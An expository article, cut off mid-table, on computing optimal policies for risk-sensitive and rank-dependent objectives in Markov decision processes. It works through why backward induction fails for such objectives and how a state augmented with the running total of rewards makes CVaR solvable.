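# Computing optimal policies for non-expected-utility objectives in sequential decision problems

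## What are non-expected-utility objectives in sequential decisions?

A sequential decision problem requires several choices in a row, with chance events between them. Investors, doctors, engineers and designers of learning software face such problems. The usual aim is to maximize the average amount of money, or the average utility that the decision maker attaches to it. But a pension fund may care about the mean of its worst 5% of years, and a cautious person may give a small chance of ruin more weight than its probability. These are non-expected-utility objectives, which rank plans by the whole probability distribution of results in a way that no average of utilities can reproduce. Dynamic programming, which solves the last decisions first, efficiently finds the best plan for an average, but it can return the wrong plan for most non-expected-utility objectives.

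### Decision trees and Markov decision processes

A firm has a new product and two years to profit from it. The firm can license the product, which pays 45 immediately and ends the decision problem, or launch it. A launch meets strong or weak demand with probability one half each. Under strong demand, the firm earns 60 in the first year and 40 in the second. Under weak demand, it earns nothing in the first year and can then either sell the product line for 30 or persist, which earns 40 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2.

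A decision tree represents this as branching paths. The firm chooses at decision nodes, outcomes occur with given probabilities at chance nodes, and each path ends with a total. The firm has three possible plans: license; launch, then sell if demand is weak; or launch, then persist if demand is weak.

A finite Markov decision process (MDP) holds the same information more compactly. It consists of

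- a finite set of states (here start, strong, weak and closed) and a finite set of actions in each;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward r(s, a, s′) for each such move;
- a horizon T, the number of steps, and a discount factor γ, which shrinks later rewards.

The return is the discounted total, r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T. The example assumes γ = 1 throughout, so a launch into strong demand returns 100; with γ = 0.9 it would return 96. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An MDP merges all histories that end in the same state, while a tree gives each history its own node, so a process with few states can unfold into a very large tree.

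A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and, with a finite horizon, the time; a stationary policy depends only on the state. A history-dependent policy may use everything observed so far. These distinctions don't matter in the firm's two-year problem, because only one history leads to each state. But suppose the firm then starts afresh with a second product. A Markov policy must choose the same way whether the first product earned 100 or nothing, while a history-dependent policy can launch the second product after a success and license it after a failure.

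Godbout and Durand (2025) recall in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that some Markov policy always maximises the mean return, so a policy gains nothing from using the history before the current state. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that with risk-averse objectives, there may be no optimal policy that is stationary, or even one that is deterministic.

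### The mean and expected utility

Write V(s, t) for the highest mean reward obtainable from state s at time t onwards. The Bellman equation for a finite horizon is

V(s, t) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′, t+1) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′ and V is zero at the end. In the example, persisting under weak demand has mean 32 and selling has 30, so the weak state is worth 32. The strong state is worth 40. Launching is therefore worth ½(60 + 40) + ½(0 + 32) = 66, well above the license fee of 45.

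The Bellman equation saves work because the overall mean is the mean of the conditional means. One number per state therefore summarizes everything that can follow, and the best action under weak demand stays the best whatever happens elsewhere in the tree. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) deterministic Markov policies, but solving the equation takes only 200 averages. Over an infinite horizon with γ below 1, the same V appears on both sides of the equation, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to it. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) gives this version.

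Expected utility replaces each final amount x with a utility u(x) and takes the mean: EU(X) = Σ p(x) u(x). A concave u expresses aversion to risk. The independence axiom distinguishes this model from others by requiring that whatever two mixtures of lotteries share does not affect the preference between them. If someone prefers lottery P to lottery Q, then for any third lottery R and any probability λ above zero, they also prefer "P with probability λ, otherwise R" to "Q with probability λ, otherwise R".

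On a tree with utilities at its ends, the axiom allows a planner to solve a branch in isolation. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) works through such a tree, where c is the price of a newspaper. A final chance node has expected utility 0.7(10 − c) + 0.3(15 − c) = 11.5 − c, and this value then replaces the node and everything after it.

### Objectives that use the whole distribution

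Let X be the return from launching and persisting, which is 100 with probability 0.5, 40 with probability 0.4, and 0 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 66. All values calculated below are for this lottery.

**Rank-dependent utility (RDU).** RDU, proposed by the economist John Quiggin, lets people overweight bad outcomes by making each outcome's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability. Transforming each probability separately does not work. *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2001) shows that if each weight depends only on its outcome's own probability, and the weights must sum to one, the model reduces to expected utility. Early models let the weights sum to something else, but then improving one of a lottery's outcomes could make the lottery rank lower. Diecidue and Wakker illustrate the role of rank with a pessimist who faces 30, 20 and 10 with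 equal chances and gives them weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If the 20 becomes 0, the 10 loses some of its weight because it is no longer the worst outcome.

The formula uses an increasing weighting function φ with φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1:

RDU(X) = Σ [ φ(P(X ≥ x)) − φ(P(X > x)) ] · u(x).

With u(x) = x and φ(p) = p², the weight on 100 is 0.5² = 0.25, the weight on 40 is 0.9² − 0.5² = 0.56, and the weight on 0 is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The value is 47.4. A convex φ, like this one, represents pessimism because it shifts weight towards bad outcomes. A concave φ represents optimism, and φ(p) = p gives expected utility.

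**Value at risk (VaR).** VaR at level α is the α-quantile of the return, the smallest z for which P(X ≤ z) is at least α. For the lottery, VaR at α = 0.2 is 40. VaR does not depend on how far outcomes fall below the quantile, so it would still be 40 if the lottery's 0 were −1,000.

**Conditional value at risk (CVaR).** CVaR at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns. Three formulas give the same number:

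The conditional value at risk of X at level α is CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_β(X) dβ = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[max(z − X, 0)] }. It equals the lowest mean of X under any reweighting that multiplies no probability by more than 1/α.

At α = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of the 0.1 chance of 0 and a further 0.1 taken from the chance of 40, so CVaR is 20. The second formula gives the same value at z = 40, since 40 − 5 × (0.1 × 40) = 20. The third multiplies the probability of each piece by five, giving each a weight of one half. The common textbook description of CVaR as the mean of outcomes no higher than VaR is correct only for continuous distributions. Here it would give 32, because it would include the full probability of 40. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α falls to zero it approaches the worst possible outcome.

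A **spectral risk measure** is a weighted average of CVaRs at several levels. For example, half the CVaR at 0.2 plus half the mean gives ½ · 20 + ½ · 66 = 43. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) introduced the family and associated each member with a "risk aversion function", which assigns weights to the quantiles and never gives a better quantile more weight than a worse one. These measures are exactly RDU with linear utility and convex φ. CVaR at level α has φ(p) = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α), and φ(p) = p² gives the average of CVaR over all levels with density 2α, which is again 47.4.

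**The entropic risk measure.** This is the certainty equivalent of an exponential utility function, the sure amount with the same expected utility as the lottery:

ERM_β(X) = −(1/β) · log E[exp(−βX)], with β > 0.

At β = 0.02 the value is 52.9. For small β it is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance, which is 53.2 here. This objective ranks lotteries as an expected utility does, so it satisfies the independence axiom, and it belongs in this list mainly as a building block. Awkwardly, β has units, so a firm that counts in cents instead of euros must divide β by 100 to keep the same preferences.

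**Entropic value at risk (EVaR).** For each β, a standard inequality (Chernoff's) gives an amount z such that the chance of ending at or below z is at most α. That amount is ERM_β(X) + (log α)/β. EVaR is the highest of these bounds:

EVaR_α(X) = sup over β > 0 of { ERM_β(X) + (log α)/β }.

At α = 0.2 the best β is about 0.075 and EVaR is about 6.8. EVaR never exceeds CVaR at the same level, and CVaR never exceeds VaR. Like CVaR, EVaR is the lowest mean under a reweighting of the probabilities, but here the relative entropy between the new and old probabilities may not exceed −log α.

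**Cumulative prospect theory**, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1992 model, measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. One weighting function applies to the chance of gaining at least a given amount, and another to the chance of losing at least a given amount. A value function, usually steeper for losses than for gains, replaces utility, and the objective is the weighted sum of the values of all gains and losses. If the firm takes the license fee of 45 as its reference, X becomes a gain of 55 and losses of 5 and 45. With p² as both weighting functions, the gain has weight 0.25, the smaller loss 0.24 and the larger loss 0.01. These weights sum to 0.5, whereas RDU weights always sum to 1.

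The choice of objective settles which of the firm's three plans is best:

| Objective | Launch, persist | Launch, sell | License | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 66 | 65 | 45 | persist |
| RDU, φ(p) = p², linear utility | 47.4 | 47.5 | 45 | sell |
| VaR at 0.2 | 40 | 30 | 45 | license |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 45 | license |
| Half CVaR at 0.2, half mean | 43 | 47.5 | 45 | sell |
| Entropic, β = 0.02 | 52.9 | 53.6 | 45 | sell |
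| EVaR at 0.2 | 6.8 | 30 | 45 | license |

Licensing ranks first under both VaR and CVaR, but the second choice differs. Under VaR, persisting ranks above selling because its one-in-ten chance of ending with nothing lies below the quantile.

### Why anyone holds such objectives

One reason to use other objectives is that expected utility rules out choices that many people make and, on reflection, stand by. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In its usual form, people first choose between 1 million for certain and a gamble that pays 5 million with probability 0.10, 1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. Many take the certain million. They then choose between a 0.11 chance of 1 million and a 0.10 chance of 5 million, and many of the same people choose the 0.10 chance of 5 million.

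Under expected utility, no utility function fits both choices, because the first implies 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) and the second implies the reverse. The two problems differ only in the outcome of a 0.89 chance that both options share, which is 1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. Under the independence axiom, this shared part should not affect the choice. RDU can fit both choices, for example with φ(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for 0, 1 million and 5 million. The certain million is then worth 1 and the gamble 0.990, while in the second problem the chance of 1 million is worth 0.0121 and the chance of 5 million 0.02. Diecidue and Wakker add that measured weighting functions are often concave for small probabilities and convex for larger ones, which would explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

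Researchers disagree about whether these choices are errors or legitimate preferences. A planner who treats them as legitimate needs algorithms that respect them. The second reason, concern with bad tails, does not depend on this dispute. In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a survey of control methods, Wang and Chapman (2021) object that the mean ignores every other feature of the distribution. Planning for the worst case requires a trustworthy bound on what can go wrong, and it can produce policies too cautious to use. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, prefer measures of the lower tail to variance, because variance counts unexpectedly good outcomes as risk.

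Bank regulations use measures of the lower tail. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2022, banks that use their own models must compute expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, at a 97.5% confidence level. The Bank for International Settlements, which publishes the Basel rules, describes this measure as an average of the losses beyond VaR. The same rules still use VaR for the risk that borrowers default, at a 99.9% confidence level over one year.

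Optimising a quantile also causes problems in radiotherapy. Morén, Larsson and Carlsson Tedgren (2019), in *An extended dose–volume model in high dose‐rate brachytherapy*, studied treatment with a radiation source placed inside the body. Planners commonly judge a plan by the share of the tumour that receives the prescribed dose. Software that maximises the lowest dose within 95% of the tumour will underdose the remaining 5% for a negligible gain, although underdosing even 1% can greatly reduce the chance of controlling the tumour. Morén and colleagues added the CVaR of the dose to the objective and, in ten prostate cases, raised the dose to the least irradiated part. They applied CVaR to tumour volume rather than to random outcomes, and the plan is a single decision, but they corrected the same defect that VaR shows in the firm's lottery.

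### Signs and levels

Published papers disagree on signs and levels, and a formula copied from one into another can turn caution into recklessness. The convention from here on is that outcomes are rewards to be maximised, that a level α refers to the worst fraction α, and that φ applies to the probability of getting at least a given amount. Godbout and Durand define CVaR in this way, and Diecidue and Wakker define RDU in this way. Other works need translation:

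| Work | What differs | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Hau and colleagues | VaR is the upper quantile, the point where P(X ≤ z) first exceeds α | matters only where P(X ≤ z) equals α over an interval |
| Benyamine and colleagues | VaR at α is the (1 − α)-quantile | replace α by 1 − α |
| Wang and Chapman | outcomes are costs to be minimised | reverse the sign; the bad tail is the upper one |
| Basel Committee | losses, with a confidence level | 97.5% becomes α = 0.025 |

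The gap between upper and lower quantiles can be large. At α = 0.1, the lower quantile of the firm's lottery is 0 and the upper quantile is 40.

For RDU, *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (Jin, Laeven and den Hertog, 2025) minimises losses and applies its weighting function h to P(X ≤ x). The weighting function in this report is φ(p) = 1 − h(1 − p), so pessimism corresponds to a convex φ and a concave h.

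Objectives also differ in which uncertainty the risk measure covers. Benyamine and colleagues treat the transition probabilities as unknown, take the mean over everything else, and apply the risk measure only to uncertainty about the model. In other work, the probabilities are known and the risk measure applies to the return itself.

### Static and nested objectives

In a problem with several steps, a risk measure ρ can be applied in two ways. A static objective, which some authors call precommitted, applies ρ once to the total return as seen from the start: ρ(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T). A nested objective applies ρ at every step to the value of what follows: ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂ + … + ρ(r_T))), where each inner ρ uses probabilities conditional on the earlier steps. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that writers on reinforcement learning use "dynamic" and "nested" as synonyms, although strictly speaking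 a dynamic risk measure need not be nested.

The static and nested values coincide for the mean but not for CVaR. For example, launching and persisting has a static CVaR of 20 at level 0.2. The nested calculation begins in the weak state, where the worst fifth of outcomes from persisting is the 0.2 chance of nothing, so that state is worth 0. At the start, weak demand has probability one half and fills the whole of the worst fifth, so the plan is also worth 0. The nested version takes the worst fifth of a worst fifth, which is a different quantity from the static CVaR and depends on how finely time is divided into steps. The entropic measure avoids this problem because, with exponential utility, the inner and outer calculations combine to give the static value, which is 52.9 at β = 0.02. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) states that a nested objective differs from the static one outside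 the entropic case.

A firm that cares about the worst fifth of its two-year results has a static objective. From here on, the name of a risk measure refers to its static version unless stated otherwise.

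## Why does backward induction fail?

Backward induction fixes the choice at a late decision node using only the part of the tree that follows it. This works when the objective is the mean, but under rank-dependent utility (RDU) an outcome's weight depends on its rank among all the outcomes of the plan, including those that can no longer occur once the person reaches the node. Backward induction can therefore produce the wrong plan even in a tree with a single decision.

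### A tree with one decision

With probability 0.5 a person gets 100 and the problem ends. Otherwise she reaches node D, where she chooses between A, which pays 40 for certain, and B, which pays 100 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. She ranks lotteries by RDU with linear utility and φ(p) = p².

Backward induction starts at D. There A is worth 40 and B is worth 0.6² × 100 = 36, so the procedure selects A and discards B. But the person has only two plans, and she can check the result by applying RDU to the whole distribution of each:

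| Plan | Distribution seen from the start | RDU |
|---|---|---|
| A at D | 100 with probability 0.5, 40 with probability 0.5 | 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 40 = 55 |
| B at D | 100 with probability 0.8, 0 with probability 0.2 | 0.64 × 100 = 64 |

The plan with B is better by 9. (If she sets out with that plan and evaluates her options afresh at D, she will prefer to switch to A.)

The two calculations give different results because they divide the weight within B differently. At D, the 100 has a weight of 0.36 and the zero has 0.64. The outcomes at D have a combined weight of 0.75 when calculated from the start. If she chooses B, 0.39 of weight goes to the 100 and 0.36 to the zero, so the 100 gets 52% of the combined weight instead of 36%.

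The right choice at D therefore depends on the rest of the tree. If the other branch pays x instead of 100, A is right when x is below 70, and B is right when x is above 70. At x = 0, the plan with A is worth 10 and the plan with B is worth 9. If the other branch still pays 100 but the probability of reaching D varies, A is right only when that probability exceeds 10/11.

In a larger problem the planner doesn't yet know these facts when she works on D, because they depend on earlier actions she has not yet chosen. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel show the same difficulty with a different objective in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*. They maximise the mean return of a two-step process, subject to the probability of a positive return being at least 0.5. In one of the intermediate states, a bold action has a mean of 1.2 but only a 0.2 chance of a positive return, while a cautious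 action has a mean of 0.2 and a 0.6 chance. The best deterministic policy takes the bold action there and has a mean of 1.12. It still meets the constraint because the process enters that state with probability only 0.2 and the other state makes up the shortfall. A planner who works backwards and imposes the constraint on each state separately has to reject the bold action, and her policy has a mean of 0.92. If randomised policies are allowed, the gap narrows, with a mean of 1.29 for her policy and 1.32 for the best one.

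In the tree above, backward induction can be rescued by adjusting the weighting function at D. With weights of 0.52 and 0.48 on B's outcomes, B is worth 52 at D, and 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 52 gives the correct 64. Stomper and Vierø (2015), in *Iterated Expectations under Rank-Dependent Expected Utility and Model Consistency*, asked when such step-by-step valuation is possible in general. They require the adjusted preferences to remain of the RDU type, and they consider options that all rank the possible events in the same order. Even then, every outcome on one branch must be at least as good as every outcome on the other, and the adjustment must be tailored to that split. The tree meets the first condition because nothing at D beats 100. If the other branch paid 50, one of B's outcomes would be better than that and the other worse, so the method would fail. Stomper and Vierø consider their conditions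 so restrictive that they amount to an impossibility result.

### Independence and translation

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, identify two properties that an objective must have if backward induction is to find the best policy in every problem. For an objective that ranks lottery P at least as high as lottery Q, they are:

- **Independence.** As in the axiom behind expected utility, P still ranks at least as high as Q after the same mixing of both with any third lottery R.
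- **Translation.** For any constant c, P with c added to every outcome ranks at least as high as Q with c added to every outcome.

In a backward step, the planner mixes the continuations from the possible next states, which requires independence, and adds the reward earned on the way, which requires translation. Marthe and colleagues prove that both properties are necessary by building a small tree for each. If an objective violates independence, one branch of a chance node leads to a choice between P and Q and the other leads to R, as in the tree with node D. If it violates translation, the person collects a sure reward c and then chooses between P and Q. In both trees backward induction selects P, although the plan with Q is better when evaluated from the start.

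Expected utility always has the independence property, but most utility functions violate translation. With the utility function √x, for example, the better option at D depends on what was earned earlier. If nothing was earned, A has expected utility √40 ≈ 6.32 and B has 0.6 × √100 = 6, so A is better. After an earlier reward of 100, A has √140 ≈ 11.83 and B has 0.6 × √200 + 0.4 × √100 ≈ 12.49, so B is better. Even an earlier reward of 1 is enough to reverse the ranking. Maximising the chance that the return reaches a target is also an expected-utility objective, and it has the same problem because whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the person still needs.

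By contrast, RDU with linear utility satisfies translation: adding c to every outcome adds c to the value, because the weights sum to one. But it violates independence, as the tree with node D shows.

CVaR and VaR also satisfy translation and violate independence. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for CVaR at level ½, which is the mean of the worst half of outcomes. A certain 0 has a CVaR of 0, while an even gamble between −1 and 2 has a CVaR of −1. If each option is mixed evenly with a certain 2, the first still has a CVaR of 0. The second now gives −1 with probability ¼ and 2 otherwise, so its CVaR is ½ and the ranking reverses. The same lotteries work for VaR at level ½, which is 0 against −1 before the mixing and 0 against 2 afterwards.

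| Objective | Independence | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | holds | holds |
| Exponential utility (entropic risk measure) | holds | holds |
| Other expected utility, such as √x | holds | fails |
| RDU with linear utility and φ(p) = p² | fails | holds |
| CVaR at a level strictly between 0 and 1 | fails | holds |
| VaR | fails | holds |

### The older result on decision trees

A decision tree can be solved by rolling it back from its ends or by listing every complete plan with its overall probabilities. *Rolling Back Decision Trees Requires the Independence Axiom!* (LaValle and Wapman, 1986) showed that the two methods can agree in general only under the independence axiom.

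Hazen (1987), in *Does Rolling Back Decision Trees Really Require the Independence Axiom?*, attributes the conflict to the mistake of converting the tree into a list of plans, and holds that most analyses that work through the tree are sound without independence. But rejecting the conversion means replacing the static objective with a nested one. In the tree with node D, the nested value of the plan with B is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 36 = 52, which is below 55, so A is the better choice under that objective.

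*Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis* (Sarin and Wakker, 1994) makes Hazen's solution harder to accept. It assumes only that the planner folds back the tree and that she may swap two consecutive chance nodes with no decision between them. In its example, an ice-cream vendor's profit depends on the weather, warm or cold, and on the crowd, big or small. The vendor's prospects should not depend on which of the two the analyst draws first.

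Under rank-dependent utility (RDU), the value obtained by folding back a tree can depend on the order of its chance events. In one example, the four combinations of weather (warm or cold) and crowd (big or small) are equally likely. Profit is 100 on a warm day with a big crowd, 0 on a warm day with a small crowd, and 40 on any cold day. With the probability weighting function φ(p) = p², folding back gives 28.75 if the weather comes first and 21.25 if the crowd comes first, while a single chance node with all four combinations gives 26.25. The mean profit is 45 in all three trees.

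Sarin and Wakker's proof uses separable events. An event is separable if the choice between two options that pay the same outside it doesn't depend on what they pay there. Folding back the weather-first tree makes "warm" and "cold" separable, and folding back the crowd-first tree does the same for "big" and "small". A 1968 theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman then implies that every event is separable, which is the independence principle. The proof doesn't require given probabilities or a rule for multiplying them.

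These results concern preferences that rank every pair of options. In *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) also allow rules that select a set of acceptable options and may leave some of them unranked. They call a solution subtree perfect if its choices within every subtree match the solution of that subtree considered alone. RDU fails this test because its choice at D is B in the full tree but A in the subtree. For the wider class of rules, Huntley and Troffaes prove that subtree perfectness is sufficient but not necessary for backward induction to work.

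### The theorem of Marthe, Garivier and Vernade

Independence leaves a large class of objectives standing, since every expected utility satisfies it. Marthe and colleagues add translation and determine exactly what remains.

They consider a finite horizon without discounting and an idealised form of backward induction that carries back the entire probability distribution of the future return, rather than one number per state. At each state, the algorithm computes the distribution that each action would produce, applies the objective to it, and keeps the best action. They call an objective Bellman optimisable if this algorithm finds an optimal policy in every Markov decision process (MDP). If an objective fails here, the cause cannot be that the future was reduced to a single number. RDU fails in this way in the tree with node D, where the algorithm has both full distributions but still compares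 40 with 36 and discards B.

The theorem states that the only continuous Bellman optimisable objectives are the mean, exponential utility, and increasing functions of either. An objective is continuous if it gives similar values to any two distributions whose quantiles differ little on average. Exponential utility includes the risk-seeking version, in which the parameter β of the entropic risk measure is negative.

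The proof has four steps.

1. A Bellman optimisable objective must satisfy independence and translation, as the two small trees show.

2. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, any continuous ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence is the ranking by E[f(X)] for some utility function f. This is the step that eliminates RDU, CVaR and every other continuous objective that isn't equivalent to an expected utility. It remains to find which functions f also satisfy translation.

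3. Let m(h) be the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or h, so that f(m(h)) = ½f(0) + ½f(h). By translation, the two stay equally good when an amount x is added to both:

½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h) = f(x + m(h)) for all x and h.

4. Differentiate this equation with respect to h and set h = 0, which gives m′(0) = ½. Differentiating a second time and setting h = 0 again gives

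f″(x) = 4m″(0) · f′(x) for all x.

If m″(0) is zero, f is a straight line and the objective is the mean. Otherwise f(x) = c₁ exp(kx) + c₂ with k = 4m″(0), which is exponential utility. For a risk-averse person k is negative and equals −β.

Step 3 requires that a person who would accept 40 in place of a gamble would also accept 140 in place of the same gamble with 100 added to every outcome. This means her attitude to a given risk cannot change as she grows richer. Only linear and exponential utility functions have this property.

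The theorem assumes continuity, so discontinuous objectives can be exceptions. VaR is discontinuous, but it still fails because step 1 doesn't use continuity. The worst possible return is also discontinuous, since a tiny chance of disaster can change it by a large amount, but it passes both tests. Backward induction optimises it by assuming the worst next state at every step. This objective is still a limiting case of the exponential family, because the entropic risk measure converges to it as β grows without bound.

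### The Bellman equation for exponential utility

For exponential utility, backward induction needs only a change of formula. Howard and Matheson published the method in 1972. In the notation used here, with β > 0 for a risk-averse person and V equal to zero at the end, the equation is

V(s, t) = max over a of { −(1/β) · log Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp( −β [ r(s, a, s′) + V(s′, t+1) ] ) }.

V(s, t) is the highest entropic value obtainable from state s at time t onward. The recursion is exact because the exponential of a sum is a product. A reward earned earlier multiplies the expected exponential of every continuation by the same factor, so it cannot change their ranking. Combining the possible next states takes only an ordinary average of exponentials. The method needs one number per state and about the same amount of computation as maximizing the mean.

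At node D with β = 0.02, A is worth 40 and B is worth −50 × log(0.6e⁻² + 0.4) ≈ 36.6, so the equation selects A. At the start, the plan with A is worth 61.5 and the plan with B 58.8, so this person prefers A at both stages. The person with φ(p) = p² also prefers A at D, by a similar margin, but prefers the plan with B at the start.

### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ below 1, a backward step multiplies the future return by γ before adding the current reward. As Marthe and colleagues point out, the ranking of continuations must then stay the same when their returns are multiplied by γ and when a constant is added. The mean meets this condition, but exponential utility does not, because a person with exponential utility is less averse to a gamble when all its stakes shrink by the same factor.

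Suppose β = 0.02 and γ = 0.9. If D is the present state, A is worth 40 and B is worth 36.6, so A is better. If D lies two steps ahead, discounting multiplies its payoffs by 0.81. This has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying β by 0.81, which gives 0.0162. At that value B is worth 40.5 and is the better plan, but an equation that uses β = 0.02 at every step would still choose A.

The repair is to let the risk parameter shrink with time, a method that Chung and Sobel published in 1987. Counting steps from t = 0, set β_t = βγᵗ and solve

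V(s, t) = max over a of { −(1/β_t) · log Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp( −β_t [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, t+1) ] ) }.

Since β_t · γ = β_{t+1}, the value from the next step already has the parameter required at the current step, so the recursion is exact again. However, the best action in a state can now depend on the time, even if the rewards and transition probabilities never change. As t grows, β_t approaches zero and the choices approach those that maximise the mean.

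The derivation above gives γʰ as the factor for step h. Marthe and colleagues describe this repair but print the factor as γ⁻ʰ, which would make the person increasingly risk-averse over time. *Risk-Sensitive Dividend Problems* (2013), which studies an insurer with exponential utility, has the same shrinking factor as the derivation. It also treats the current risk parameter as part of the state, so the decision rule depends on the state and the parameter instead of the state and the time.

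### What lies outside the theorem

The theorem of Marthe and colleagues concerns what backward induction can guarantee in every MDP. Backward induction may still return the right plan for a particular problem under RDU, as it does in the tree with node D when the other branch pays less than 70. The theorem also does not imply that the best plan is hard to recognise. Two evaluations are enough to find the plan worth 64 here, but the search becomes difficult in larger problems because the number of plans grows quickly with the size of the problem.

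Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. For example, the variance of the return can be computed exactly by backward recursion if the planner tracks both the mean and the mean square. If G is the return after a reward r, then E[(r + G)²] = r² + 2r · E[G] + E[G²], so the mean and mean square for the next states determine those for the current state. More generally, Marthe and colleagues show that such recursions exist for moments of any order and for their products with an exponential. No such finite set of numbers is known for CVaR or VaR, and a planner who evaluates a policy step by step generally needs the return distribution or an approximation of it.

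Most importantly, the theorem applies to policies that see only the original state and the time. A planner can avoid this limitation by adding information to the state, such as the rewards accumulated so far. Marthe and colleagues note that earlier work by Nicole Bäuerle, with Jonathan Ott and with Ulrich Rieder, does this and doesn't contradict their result. With this running total in the state, the person with square-root utility can choose A at D when she has earned nothing and B when she has earned 100. The objective then applies to the running total plus the future return, so the planner no longer needs the translation property.

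Ávila Pires and colleagues identified which objectives this extension can handle. Their version of backward induction tracks a whole return distribution for each combination of state and running total. For a finite horizon, they prove that it works if and only if the ranking of distributions is preserved under mixing, much as independence requires, and under multiplication of all outcomes by γ. Without discounting, the second condition always holds and every expected utility qualifies. With discounting, √x still qualifies on non-negative amounts, because √(γx) = √γ·√x. Exponential utility doesn't qualify and needs the changing risk parameter instead.

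They also found an objective that isn't an expected utility but meets the conditions in the undiscounted case. It equals 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise. Like the worst possible return, it is discontinuous. For discounted problems with an infinite horizon, their guarantee requires a stronger form of continuity, under which only expected utilities qualify. It is not known whether that requirement is necessary.

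Tracking the running total therefore corrects for a failure of translation but not for a failure of independence. In the tree with node D, the person has always earned nothing when she reaches D, so recording her earnings adds no information, and backward induction under RDU still picks A. CVaR also violates independence, and Ávila Pires and colleagues confirm that their method cannot optimise it by comparing the CVaR of each continuation. They instead optimise it by replacing it with an expected utility and choosing a suitable starting value for the running total.

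## How does remembering past rewards make CVaR solvable?

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, turn maximising CVaR into a family of expected-utility problems, one for each threshold value. If the state includes the running total of rewards, backward induction can solve each problem, and the planner then picks the best threshold. Bäuerle and Ott minimise costs and write τ for 1 − α, but the formulas below use rewards and α.

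### The threshold formula

The method starts from the formula that expresses CVaR as a maximum, which R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − (1/α) · E[(b − X)₊] }.

Here (x)₊ stands for max(x, 0), and E[(b − X)₊] is the mean shortfall below b, where a return above b counts as a shortfall of zero.

Raising b by a small amount δ increases the first term by δ and the mean shortfall by δ times the probability that the return is below b. Because the formula divides the mean shortfall by α, raising b increases the formula's value as long as that probability is less than α. The best b is therefore the α-quantile, which is VaR. At that b, only the worst fraction α of returns contributes to the shortfall. Dividing the mean shortfall by α gives the average distance between b and those returns, and subtracting this distance from b gives their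 mean, which is CVaR.

In the tree with node D, the plan with B returns 0 with probability 0.2 and 100 otherwise. At b = 100 its mean shortfall is 20, so with α = 0.4 the formula gives 100 − 20/0.4 = 50. Moving b in either direction lowers the value, to 45 at b = 90 and 35 at b = 110, so the plan's CVaR is 50. The plan with A returns 40 or 100 with equal probability, so the worst 40% of its outcomes are all 40 and its CVaR is 40.

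Ordinary backward induction does not find the better plan. At D, option B gives a reward of 0 with probability 0.4. That outcome makes up the entire worst 40%, so B on its own has a CVaR of 0, compared with 40 for A.

### Swapping the two maximisations

The planner wants the policy π whose return X has the highest CVaR. With the threshold formula, she maximises over π and over b, and the order of two maximisations makes no difference:

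max over π of CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − (1/α) · min over π of E[(b − X)₊] }.

The swap can fail with the formula that defines CVaR as the lowest mean under a set of reweightings, because swapping the order of a maximum and a minimum can change the result.

For a fixed b, the remaining problem is to minimise the mean shortfall, which is the same as maximising expected utility with utility −(b − x)₊. This objective satisfies independence but not translation, so adding the running total of rewards to the state is enough to make backward induction work.

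Let c be the remaining threshold, b minus the running total. Write W(s, c, t) for the lowest mean shortfall obtainable from state s at time t. Without discounting,

W(s, c, t) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · W(s′, c − r(s, a, s′), t+1), with W(s, c, T) = (c)₊.

Each reward lowers the remaining threshold c, and whatever is left at the end is the shortfall. Bäuerle and Ott prove that no policy does better than the one this recursion finds, even if it uses the whole history, because the current state and c contain everything about the past that matters.

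On the tree, the person has earned nothing when she reaches D, so c equals b there. Option A leaves a shortfall of (b − 40)₊, and option B leaves 0.4b on average for b between 0 and 100. The calculation for five thresholds is:

| b | Shortfall at D under A | Shortfall at D under B | Choice | Mean shortfall from the start | b − shortfall/0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 16 | A | 0 | 40 |
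| 60 | 20 | 24 | A | 10 | 35 |
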